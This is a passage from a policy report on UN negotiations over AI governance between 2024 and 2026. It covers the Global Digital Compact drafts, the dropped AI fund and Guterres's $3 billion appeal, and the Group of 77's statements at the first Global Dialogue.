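The drafts do not record which delegation asked for each change, but by the summer the G77 was in a poor position to resist this one. On 1 July the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, which China had drafted and developing countries had sponsored, and which also offers technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". A rich country's negotiator could fairly ask why the Group's members objected to wording in the Compact that they had just put forward themselves. The third revision, ten days after the resolution was adopted, repeated the phrase in the new principle 8 (l).

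That principle met another of the Group's requests without committing countries to much. In April the Group had asked the drafters to make "means of implementation" (UN shorthand for the money, skills and technology that countries need to carry out what they sign) a theme of every objective. The second revision said that closing digital divides would require means that were "adequate, sufficient and predictable". The third revision dropped those adjectives and promised instead to enhance partnerships. The request for monitoring also had little success. The zero draft had suggested that an annual report might cover financial commitments and pledges, but the first revision left this out.

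The word "voluntary" was back in UN drafting by October 2025, when a United States markup of a text for the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society referred to technology transfer "on voluntary and mutually agreed terms". The tracked changes do not make clear who added the word.

### From a fund to a report

In the zero draft, states would have asked the Secretary-General to establish a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development. It was to pay for data sets, for compute to run existing models on local data, for training, and for AI applications that served the Sustainable Development Goals. The target for its launch in 2025 was $100 million in voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations.

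The proposed $100 million was a modest sum. Split equally among the G77's members, it would have come to about $750,000 each. The big American cloud companies are projected to spend as much on capital investment every hour or so in 2026. But a fund has an account, staff and regular opportunities to ask governments for contributions, and once it exists, its supporters can argue for expanding it.

The second revision kept the fund but named no sum and gave it a vaguer purpose, to "catalyze" capacity building. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) noted the lighter language there and elsewhere. The third revision dropped the fund, and states merely invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". Paragraph 63 of the adopted compact was somewhat stronger. It requested voluntary options that took into account a UN advisory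 body's recommendation of a global fund. The Secretary-General delivered the resulting report on 2 July 2025, according to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET).

The best evidence of who resisted the fund concerns new UN mechanisms in general. Early in the process, the United States urged participants to be "practical about the scope" of the Compact. Lynch (2024) reports in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* that, in a confidential paper in April 2024, the administration called new UN mechanisms for governing AI "premature" until states had a clearer understanding of what existing agencies could not do. The administration preferred to strengthen existing bodies.

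The G77 had made a similar point three weeks earlier, in the statement in which it rejected the caveats on technology. It said that states should consider new mechanisms only if these filled gaps or reinforced existing arrangements, given their cost and the UN's shortage of cash. A fund financed by donations would have put little strain on the UN budget, so the argument applied better to panels and offices. But the G77 did not single out the fund for support in that statement, and a proposal is easier to remove when its intended beneficiaries are lukewarm about new institutions.

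The third revision went out under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. More than ten objected, including the United States, Russia, the EU and the G77, according to *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) by DENIC, Germany's internet domain registry. Western governments complained that the chapters on data, AI and follow-up created new institutions and processes. The fourth version differed only slightly, and it also drew objections at the end of August. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reports that these came from Russia and some G77 members, including India, Iran and Eritrea, which mainly objected to the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns, rather than to terms on money or technology.

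### Who takes part in the talks

Successive drafts of the Compact mostly moved toward what developing countries wanted on participation. The zero draft proposed a meeting of experts from business, academia, civil society and "government AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices". Few developing countries had such an institute in 2024. The first revision proposed an International Contact Group of government officials responsible for AI safety, which was hardly better for countries that had no such officials. From the second revision on, the meeting was open to member states whether or not they had such institutes or officials.

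The text on the Scientific Panel changed in a similar way. The first two drafts did not specify where its members should come from, but the second revision required "balanced geographic representation". It also replaced "full and equal participation of all countries" with "full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries". The final text kept both changes.

The Group was less successful in securing a leading role for the UN in governing AI. That role was "central" in the zero draft, "vital" in the first revision, "critical" in the second and "important" in the third. Each successive wording was weaker, which made it easier for the G7, the OECD or a handful of companies to set the rules outside the UN.

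### The 2025 resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue

The Compact left the design of both bodies to later talks. The Assembly settled the design in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, again without a vote. The Compact also led to the digital office mentioned above, which replaced the Secretary-General's technology envoy on 1 January 2025.

The resolution gives the Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. The membership must be balanced by region and gender, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel writes an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, so it can describe risks and opportunities but cannot tell governments how to respond.

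Regional balance is a smaller gain than a seat for every country. The Panel has 40 members, so at least 153 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on it, and the others do not control what their experts write. Regional balance does give a small state a better chance that somebody on the Panel knows conditions like its own. The rule on nationality also limits the United States and China to at most four of the 40 members between them.

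All states can attend the Global Dialogue, but it cannot make binding decisions. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format" in which governments, companies, scientists and civil society exchange practices and discuss the Panel's reports. The Dialogue meets for two days a year alongside an existing conference. If every UN member spoke for three minutes, the statements would take nearly ten hours, and the paper warns against the meeting becoming a series of scripted speeches.

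Its agenda includes matters that developing countries care about. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists open-source software, open data and open AI models among the themes that negotiators added late in the drafting. The G77 can therefore raise these matters there every year, but it cannot obtain commitments on them there.

There was little money or political support for anything more ambitious. After the first draft of the resolution, a commentary on the mailing list of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, pointed out that a new forum would need new funding and that nobody had said where it would come from. Camelli and de Mooij report that the UN allocated no new regular-budget money to the Dialogue, which depends on voluntary contributions and existing staff. This matters more to poor countries, because a mission with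 three diplomats may need a donor-funded travel grant to send anyone to Geneva, while a ministry with a large AI unit can send a delegation whoever pays for the meeting.

In January 2026, at the first consultations on the Dialogue, the Group of 77 asked for "a strong intergovernmental foundation" so that states' priorities would be central to the Dialogue's outcomes. The resolution had also opened the meeting to companies, but the Group wanted governments to stay in charge. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had to accommodate both the Group's demand and the companies' participation.

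### The vote of February 2026

At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that most governments welcomed the Dialogue and only the United States pushed back. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts in a recorded vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against.

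Uruguay's delegation, speaking for the Group of 77 that day, backed the list and regretted that the appointments had gone to a vote. The Group recognised the Secretary-General's effort to choose experts from a broad range of regions, and hoped the Panel's advice would help developing countries "foster technological autonomy". It then repeated its requests for affordable financing, technology transfer and capacity building, none of which the Panel can provide.

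The vote was lopsided, but not every G77 member voted yes. There were over a dozen fewer yes votes than G77 members, and many of those votes came from outside the group. Some governments may have preferred not to oppose the United States, and others may have had no delegate in the room.

The American representative told the Assembly that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Eight days later, at a summit in New Delhi, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control", as AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. Kratsios was objecting to global governance itself, whereas the Biden administration in 2024 had doubted that the UN needed new bodies yet and might have been persuaded by evidence of a gap.

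The charge of central control looks exaggerated, because the resolution bars the panel from making prescriptions and the forum from negotiating. A more careful version of the worry is that the panel's work could later help bring about a treaty. The UN's scientific panel on climate change began in 1988 as an advisory body, and within four years governments had used its first assessment in negotiating a climate treaty. An administration that wants no treaty on AI therefore has some reason to oppose the AI panel.

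The State Department has also attacked what developing countries hope to get. Its essay *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* says the Compact and the bodies around it are pushing for every country to have its own computers, data and models, which it considers needless duplication. The G77's "technological autonomy" is fairly close to what the essay dismisses. Separate national models for all 134 G77 members might be wasteful, but that would be a reason to build regional or shared facilities, which the Compact's wording on compute and data sets already allows.

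### What each side obtained

The Compact is usually read as granting developing countries participation while leaving funding for further study and technology transfer voluntary. Its wording supports this reading. States "commit" to establish the Panel and the Dialogue and set out a procedure for doing so, and both existed within two years. On compute, states "encourage" and "promote", and on funding they request a report. Where they do "commit" on technology, the owner still sets the terms.

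The drafting history also supports this, except that the Group never really had a chance of winning preferential terms for technology. Those terms did not appear even in the first draft, whereas the fund was under negotiation for three months before it was dropped.

This is partly because the General Assembly can create panels and forums itself but owns no chips or models. It could have set up a voluntary fund, however, so the loss of the fund was a political choice.

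Developing countries also gained only a limited form of participation. They have a right to be heard in the forum and a fair share of places on the panel, but the forum takes no decisions and the panel gives no instructions. They have no vote on how anyone trains or shares AI models. This was still an improvement for governments that had been outside the G7 and OECD talks, and it should last at least until 2027, when states review the Compact and can renegotiate its wording.

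Western governments also gained a good deal from the Compact, which makes human rights law a core principle, gives companies and civil society a place in the talks, and keeps technology on commercial terms. Of these provisions, the one on human rights troubled India, Iran and Eritrea most. The Compact sets no limits on AI itself. Its closest provision is a promise to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems, which a state can keep while training a model of any size.

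## The proposed UN fund for AI capacity building

Negotiators dropped a $100 million AI fund from the Global Digital Compact in 2024 and instead asked the UN Secretary-General for a report on financing. António Guterres's report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025), proposed a fund with initial capital of $1 billion to $3 billion, at least ten times the earlier figure.

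Every option in the report is voluntary because states had asked in the Compact only for "innovative voluntary financing options". They also told Guterres to prepare the options "in consultation with potential contributors", so the likely payers had a say in the list. The Assembly could hardly have demanded more, because a duty to finance other countries' AI would need a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, which has a fund for protecting the ozone layer. A treaty on advanced AI could contain such a duty, but a draft clause that only invites contributions would offer developing countries little that they did not already have in 2025.

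The UN's web page on this part of the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone, the submission of the report, and marks it "Completed". By that measure, states have kept their promise on financing even if no one contributes any money.

### What the fund would do

Guterres sorted countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Most countries in tier 0 have no national AI strategy; in 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had none. Tier 0 countries also have unreliable electricity and internet connections, little usable data and little private investment. Countries in tier 4 build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which others base their products.

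The fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. A tier 1 country has some basic computing equipment in a university or ministry, a small pool of specialists, and pilot projects in fields such as health or farming. To get there, a country needs what Guterres called a "minimum irreducible" capacity, made up of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy and links to other countries. Local engineers would mostly adapt existing models, so the plan resembles the cheaper route that the Scientific Panel described a year later.

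He argues for grants because tier 0 and tier 1 countries offer investors too little return for the risk. Money from other pledges may not reach these countries either. In 2025, for instance, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund, but Guterres warned that several such announcements did not identify a source of funding. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

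A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other interested parties, including representatives of the recipients, would guide the fund. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and civil society and smaller donors would have an advisory group. Guterres did not specify how many seats or votes the recipients would have. His main model, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, has both donor and recipient governments on its board and releases money as countries meet agreed targets. Paying by results reassures donors, but a tier 0 government with few staff could struggle to meet the targets or document its progress.

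The AI fund could also be temporary, closing once it had met its goals. Countries that had reached tier 1 would then find it easier to borrow from development banks. In July 2026, however, the Group of 77 asked for capacity building to become "a permanent pillar of international cooperation".

### Who would pay

Governments and foundations would provide the fund's core money. Guterres also suggested other sources, some for the fund and some to run alongside it.

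| Option | Who would pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Governments and foundations | They compete with other aid |
| A share of digital transactions | Technology platforms, giving 0.01–0.05% of the value | Any company can refuse or stop |
| A share of cryptocurrency transactions | Exchanges and similar services | The same, with less stable revenue |
| Co-financing | Development banks | Recipients have to repay loans |
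| AI development bonds | Investors at first, donor governments later | Donors must commit for many years |
| Debt swaps | Creditors, by cancelling debt | The debtor must spend an equivalent sum on AI |
| Joint investment in local firms | Donors and private investors | Tier 0 countries seldom offer a return |
| Gifts in kind | Companies, universities and governments | Recipients may come to depend on the supplier |

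Because the fund would receive only a tiny share of each digital transaction, it would depend on very large volumes. To raise $1 billion a year, the participating platforms would have to handle $10 trillion in transactions at the lowest rate, or $2 trillion at the highest. Guterres pointed to the airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health initiative. But in France, which pioneered the charge, passengers pay it as a tax. A donation that companies can end whenever profits fall would be much less dependable.

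Bonds come closest to obliging governments to pay. Under the scheme that Guterres wanted to copy, governments voluntarily sign legally binding pledges to fund vaccination over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, so the Gavi Alliance, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, gets the money at once. In its first five years, the scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding. Guterres thought AI bonds would particularly suit data centres. The buildings and power supply might justify such long borrowing, but donors would still be paying for the chips years after the chips became obsolete.

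In-kind contributions could include computing time, data sets and training. Companies might offer cheap services in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". The UN would call this a concessional price, though the company would gain future customers. Guterres cited a German training programme as evidence that non-financial help works, saying that over 87% of its graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". It is hard to know what that figure measures, because individual officials do not implement national strategies.

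### The appeal for $3 billion

On 19 February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the top of the range in his 2025 report. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that he wanted the money to help developing countries gain better access to AI, whose future he said should not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires". Under the 2025 plan, $3 billion would move a group of mostly least developed, landlocked and small island states from tier 0 to tier 1 and help some countries towards tier 2, but it would not buy any of them a frontier model.

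By early December 2026 no government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged or paid anything towards the $3 billion. Neither the UN's tracking page for the Compact's financing promise nor the Group of 77's statement to the first Global Dialogue in July mentions a pledge. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) still called for "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI", five months after the appeal. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which sets out what the meeting's co-chairs saw as common ground, calls "sustained investment" essential but does not mention a fund or an amount. A donor may have made a private offer, but the fund's supporters would have had good reason to publicise it.

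In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed US$1 billion over two years to AI in poor countries, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. That would have met Guterres's lower target, but the foundation is spending the money on its own programmes, with about $400 million each for health and education and $100 million each for agriculture and for data sets in neglected languages. OpenAI has committed $50 million alongside the foundation to train health workers in Rwandan clinics.

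Whether the foundation or the UN fund pays for a useful tool matters considerably to governments, though it may not matter to the farmer or nurse who uses it. The foundation decides what to support, and its main programmes do not include regulators or national computing centres, both of which the Group of 77 wants. Recipient governments also have no seat on the foundation's board, whereas they would have one on the UN fund's.

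### Why donors hold back

Donor governments have said little publicly about this fund, so their reasons for caution have to be inferred from their aid budgets and how they treat similar bodies.

The Global Fund, the health fund that Guterres took as a model, is short of money. Human Rights Watch reported in *Donor nation cuts to global health financing affect millions* (2026) that donors had pledged $11.85 billion of the $18 billion needed for 2026–2028, and that nine of the ten leading donors had reduced their pledges. In a paper for its board, the Global Fund expected the final total to reach $12.885 billion, 28% short of the target. The Global Fund estimates that it has saved 70 million lives since 2002. A new AI fund would be asking many of the same governments for money without a comparable record.

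Guterres acknowledged the pressure on budgets but argued that cutting back on AI now would be short-sighted. He wrote that poor countries with working AI systems would become new markets, so donors should see the money as an investment rather than charity. The Group of 77 similarly says that closing the divide is in everyone's interest. These are reasonable arguments for a finance ministry to spend something on AI, but not for putting it ahead of malaria treatment, where the benefits are better established.

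Some donors also worry about duplication. In 2024 the United States preferred strengthening existing agencies to creating new UN mechanisms. Guterres accepted that a growing number of AI funds could duplicate each other's administration and compete for money. He proposed a platform on which funders would share their plans every quarter while keeping control of their own budgets. But he also cited a UN advisory body's finding that existing UN funds have little AI expertise and do not always pay governments directly. If so, relying on existing agencies would leave a gap that a new fund could fill.

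The Group of 77 has not insisted on a new institution. In July it acknowledged that the UN system already has "significant expertise" and asked for closer links between that expertise and countries' needs. It called on states to put the voluntary financing options into operation, but did not mention a global fund by name. Donors could satisfy much of that request by giving more to agencies they already support. The South Centre went further, asking for the fund by name and for technology transfer to be "mandated".

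Many donors would also rather spend through bilateral programmes or leave the work to companies. A bilateral programme lets a government choose its partners, take the credit and favour its own suppliers. Business groups in Geneva encouraged governments to rely on private money, which the Compact also favours. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) pointed to companies' existing investments and partnerships and asked governments for "supportive policy conditions".

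Private investment has so far mostly bypassed developing countries. The United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), an automatic transcript of a Geneva session, records the acting head of UNCTAD as saying that least developed and lower-middle-income countries receive only 10% of investment in strategic sectors such as AI, semiconductors and clean energy, half their share in other industries. He said a data centre needs power, cooling water, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules in the same place, and that investors go elsewhere if one is missing. This is the best argument for the fund, because countries that cannot pay to create these conditions cannot use them to attract private investment.

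### What a share of $3 billion would buy

The calculation below assumes that the UN divides $3 billion equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, and that each buys a modest national cluster of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip. It also assumes that the hardware costs $500,000 (about $31,000 per chip), that ten staff earn an average of $40,000 a year, and that the cluster draws a constant 30 kilowatts, including cooling, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Actual prices and salaries vary widely.

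| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One country's share | $3 billion ÷ 134 | $22.4 million |
| Hardware for one cluster | 16 chips and their servers | $0.5 million |
| Staff for four years | 4 × 10 × $40,000 | $1.6 million |
| Electricity for four years | 4 × about $40,000 | $0.16 million |
| One cluster for four years | Hardware, staff and electricity | About $2.3 million |
| Hardware for all 134 countries | 134 × $0.5 million | $67 million |

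The cluster would use about a tenth of each country's share. If it cost three times as much, more than two-thirds of the share would remain for training, data, connectivity and regulators. The poorest countries would come first, and Guterres did not propose equal shares. If only the 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked or small islands took part, each would get $32.6 million.

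Sixteen chips would be enough for a university to adapt small and medium-sized open-weight models and run them for local users, but far too few to train a frontier model. Buying sixteen for each of the 134 countries would cost less than the $100 million fund that negotiators removed from the Compact.

Chips cost less than the other things AI requires, such as usable data, skills and internet access. At the Geneva session, Lesotho's deputy minister said that data was a bigger barrier than compute, because most public-sector data is fragmented or unstructured. He put skills next. He also said that Lesotho's networks cover the whole country, but only half the population has access to the internet.

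Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The fund's full $3 billion would equal 0.7% of that, or less than three days' spending, and would have to last two to four years. The companies could afford to pay for it, but they invest in data centres because they expect a return, and the countries the fund is meant for offer hardly any.

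The $3 billion would not bring developing countries close to parity either. If all of it were spent on hardware at the price assumed above, it would buy about 96,000 chips for 134 countries, fewer than the largest AI companies install at a single site.

### Zambia's complaint about the second Dialogue

The money shortage also affects who can take part in the talks. The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first.

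In November 2026, Zambia abstained when a UN committee voted on a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia complained that nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Zambia is a committed supporter of the UN's work on AI. Its ambassador helped lead the negotiations on the Compact, and the Zambia Mission's *Zambia reaffirms commitment to inclusive AI capacity-building at UN event* (2026) notes that the country co-chairs a Group of Friends at the UN with China.

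Nearly every country has diplomats in New York, so holding the meeting there should make it easier for small states to attend than it was in Geneva. Bringing the officials who work on AI would still require paying for flights and hotels. At an assumed $5,000 per person, sending two officials from each of the 92 vulnerable states would cost $920,000, or about 0.03% of the sum Guterres requested in New Delhi.

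## The Group of 77 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026

The Group of 77 made four statements about the Global Dialogue in 2026. It delivered the first at an early consultation in New York on 13 January, two more at preparatory sessions on 8 and 13 May, and the last in Geneva, where the Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. The requests stayed much the same, but the wording on technology, money and rules changed enough to matter when judging what the Group might accept in a treaty.

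Some of the changes in the Group's statements reflect the different occasions. In January governments were only beginning to plan the Dialogue. By May the United Nations had sorted its themes into four clusters: the opportunities and effects of AI, the AI divide, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The Group spoke on the first two on 8 May and on the other two on 13 May. In July it had five minutes to address a hall full of ministers.

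### The terms for technology

| Date in 2026 | Technology transfer | Money | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | "in particular from developed to developing countries"; no terms | "Adequate financing" | AI should be reliable, explainable and ethical |
| 8 May | "on fair and equitable terms" | "Adequate, predictable and accessible" resources | Voluntary approaches alone are not enough |
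| 13 May | "on concessional and preferential terms" | "Improved access to financing" | Stronger accountability for companies |
| 6–7 July | No terms | Put the voluntary options into operation | Principles accepted, with support to apply them |

In January the Group of 77 indicated who should transfer technology, but not at what price. Its wording did not ask this of China, which counts itself a developing country. On 8 May the group asked for "fair and equitable terms", but that phrase has no agreed meaning as a price, so a company could argue that its ordinary licence fee is fair.

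Five days later the Group of 77 asked for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms". The phrase comes from the Sustainable Development Goals, but the group left out the qualifying words "as mutually agreed". This was its strongest request of the year on technology, and it went well beyond the "mutually agreed terms" that its members had accepted twice in 2024. The request was easy to make because no rich country had to agree to the statement.

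In July the Group of 77 said only that technology transfer must remain an integral part of the common effort, without specifying who should provide the technology or on what terms.

The Group may have softened its wording on purpose, since a milder text would have made it easier for the co-chairs to report that governments agreed. The July statement is milder in other places too. In May the Group had asked for predictable funding, but in July it asked states to use "voluntary" options. It also dropped its 8 May complaint about measures that restrict the flow of technology and its remark that voluntary approaches are not enough.

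A more mundane explanation is that diplomats seldom put contract terms into a five-minute speech. The Group's January statement had no terms either, so in July it may have returned to its usual shorthand. The statements do not show which explanation is right. But the Group did not write "mutually agreed terms" in July, so it conceded nothing and can still point to its 13 May request. A treaty that offered technology only on mutually agreed terms would match what developing countries accepted in 2024 but fall short of what they requested in May 2026.

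Zambia still raised the complaint about restrictions in Geneva, speaking for the Group of Friends on AI capacity building, which it co-chairs with China. It urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that break international law, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day. It also asked governments to protect the stability of supply chains. G77 members that wanted to object to American export controls therefore had another speaker to raise the objection.

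### Four priorities for the years after Geneva

The Group's first priority in July was to make capacity building a permanent part of international cooperation, with support for institutions as well as courses. However, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Dialogue's own current mandate allows for only one more meeting, whereas the Scientific Panel has three years.

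The second priority was money. The Group asked states to start using the voluntary options in the Secretary-General's financing report, and said that financing should become "an integral component" of global AI governance. The second request goes further than voluntary funding, because if rich countries accepted it, they could not discuss safety standards without also discussing who would pay for poorer countries to meet them.

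Some members went further than the Group and called for a fund. Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment "an empty promise" and asked states to take the proposed Global Fund for AI forward, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the automatic transcript of the second day's plenary. Zimbabwe put a fund first among its three proposals. Namibia suggested "maybe even" a fund for developing states, while Indonesia asked only for a voluntary mechanism. The Group needs every member's consent, so these differences may explain why it did not mention the fund by name. Guterres told the meeting that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund.

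Third, the Group wanted the Dialogue to turn discussion into practical help by arranging partnerships, finding openings for technical cooperation and helping countries reach the UN's experts. Since the Dialogue has no money to distribute, it would match countries with those who could help. A UN-supported network of AI centres gives some idea of how this might work. More than 20 states have nominated centres, including China, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and Senegal. Within a few months the centres had drafted a joint framework for training, access to compute and data, and help with national strategies. A Senegalese researcher who helps run the network told the Dialogue that money alone could not build capacity, but also asked donors and companies for resources.

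The Group's last priority was coherence across the UN. Under its plan, the Scientific Panel would supply evidence, governments would give political direction, and UN agencies would use both to provide practical help. The agencies' own figures support the Group's complaint that their work is poorly coordinated. A UNESCO official told the meeting that 66 UN bodies were running 623 capacity-building initiatives on AI, and that only 87 of these, or 14%, involved more than one body. Most of the output was tools and research papers, with far less training. The UN launched an improved online catalogue of the initiatives the same afternoon. Better coordination costs donors very little, so this is the easiest of the four priorities to meet and probably the least valuable.

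### Access and the capacity to shape technology

In July the Group also predicted that the next AI divide would be less about access to technology than about "the capacity to shape technology", meaning the ability to develop AI, govern it and adapt it to national conditions. The Scientific Panel had just made a similar point about access in its Preliminary Report.

A speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation asked the Dialogue who owns the AI model that a health ministry in a poor country runs, who owns the data it was trained on, and who can still run it after the grant ends. If the ministry relies on a foreign model on a foreign cloud, he said, the donor has paid for access rather than capability.

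Some of this capacity takes little computing power to build. A representative of Kyrgyzstan's High Technology Park described an open-source speech model that his colleagues had trained in six hours on eight processors. It runs on an ordinary laptop and supports more than 15 languages. The team also published the training code so that others could adapt the model to their own languages. Building such a model fits the Group's description of shaping technology, though a speech model is far simpler than a frontier system.

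The Group did not say how far "develop" extends. If it means adapting open models and building specialised systems, a treaty could ban frontier training and still allow most of this work. If it means that every country should be free to build the most powerful systems, the same ban would take away part of what the Group is asking for. Kenya, Lesotho and the Maldives all described needs that fit the first meaning, such as usable data, skills, local languages and working public institutions. Others used broader language. Zambia, speaking for the Group of Friends, claimed an equal right for all countries to design, develop and use AI, with no exception for the most advanced systems.

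The Group also said the Dialogue's success will depend on "whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships", not on the number of meetings or speeches. This is an odd test because the Group had just said access was no longer the main problem. It also has no baseline, figure or date, so a few new training partnerships would satisfy it. A test based on the Group's own argument would count the countries that can evaluate an AI system themselves, or keep one running without its original supplier.

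### Safety principles, with support to apply them

Near the end of the July statement, the Group recognised the importance of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and called transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against bias essential. But it said "these principles must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries can put them into practice.

Delegates in the hall did not hear this passage because the organisers switched off each microphone when the speaker's time ran out, and Uruguay's representative was still on the fourth priority. She had told the meeting that the full text would be available online. The cut was accidental, but it affected the material on safety because the Group had put development first.

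The words "accompanied by" suggest that help and obligations should arrive together. In May the Group had come closer to making help a condition, saying that discussions of accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful" if rich countries also help to close the divide. Indonesia's minister went further in Geneva with the slogan "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said that his country lacks compute, reliable energy and expertise, yet others expect it to meet the same high standards, so it must either take unacceptable risks or fall behind.

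This argument is strongest for duties that require skilled work. A government cannot audit an AI system without auditors, and on 13 May the Group warned against standards that many countries would lack the capacity to implement. The argument is weaker for prohibitions. A country with no large data centres can obey a ban on large training runs without changing what it does, although it would need some staff to check what foreign companies build on its territory. A treaty could therefore start its prohibitions at once and phase in the duties to inspect and report as countries receive help. The Group's wording allows this, but Indonesia's slogan, taken literally, does not.

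### Silence on limits to advanced AI

In the four statements, the Group neither offered to accept limits on advanced AI nor refused them. It did not mention frontier models, caps on training, licences for chips or a treaty. Guterres, by contrast, had told the same session that the world needed "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to verify their risks.

The Group came closest to a position in two passages of its 8 May statement, which point in opposite directions. It said that voluntary approaches alone were "insufficient to address systemic risks", which sounds like support for binding rules. But the surrounding sentences are about bias, exclusion, surveillance and manipulation, and nothing in them suggests that the Group had a loss of control over AI in mind. Later it said that governance should "support, rather than constrain, development pathways" and criticised restrictions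 on technology. A treaty that limited training runs or chip sales would impose the kind of constraint the Group objected to, unless poor countries received something that outweighed it.

The Group's silence on limits to AI training is weak evidence of opposition, because the Dialogue does not negotiate and nobody had asked the Group to accept or reject a limit. Members also differ, and some spoke more freely for themselves. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough, that countries needed enforceable rules at national and supranational level, and that AI systems must not determine their own growth outside human authority. Algeria said it was committed to reaching a "just, responsible global agreement". Bahrain announced that it was leading exploratory work with the Digital Cooperation Organization towards a study for a global AI treaty on risks. Kenya described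 interoperability as a common baseline for safety. None of these governments proposed a limit on AI training, but it would be hard to call them hostile to international rules.

Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only type of contributor to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' ranking covers both rich and poor countries, so it is only a rough guide to opinion within the G77.

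### The American, European and Chinese speeches

The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth. She said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up, which is nearly the opposite of what the Group had said on 8 May. She also said the United States was "passionate about sharing the benefits of American AI" and hoped to spread the full range of American AI technology among partner countries. Her microphone went off before she had finished, and up to then she had not mentioned a fund or technology transfer.

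Strickland's tone was friendlier than that of Michael Kratsios, who "totally" rejected global governance of AI in February, but US policy had not obviously changed. In June a State Department official opposed global AI standards but saw some value in coordination on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026).

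The European Union spoke about evidence and trust. Its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calls for a credible scientific baseline and warns against a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical advances regardless of the consequences. It also describes Europe's investment in its own supercomputers and data centres. The EU offered other countries its experience of regulation, which could help new regulators but would not provide laboratory equipment. Britain's minister was more specific, saying that a British aid programme was supporting 13 AI laboratories across Africa and Asia and helping to build tools in more than 40 African languages.

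China used much of the Group's vocabulary. Its industry minister told the plenary that every country had an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it, and that Chinese open-source models had lowered the cost of using it. In the session on AI divides, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel and for a focus on capacity building. He said digital sovereignty means that countries can choose AI products without others coercing them into taking sides (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026).

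That definition would suit a government worried about American pressure to avoid Chinese suppliers. It is narrower than the Group's idea of shaping technology, because a country that freely chooses between an American and a Chinese product is still buying technology that others have shaped. Neither Chinese speaker named a sum or the terms on which China would transfer technology.

### The co-chairs' summary

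The Dialogue ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Governments did not negotiate the summary, and it does not bind them. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network has published.

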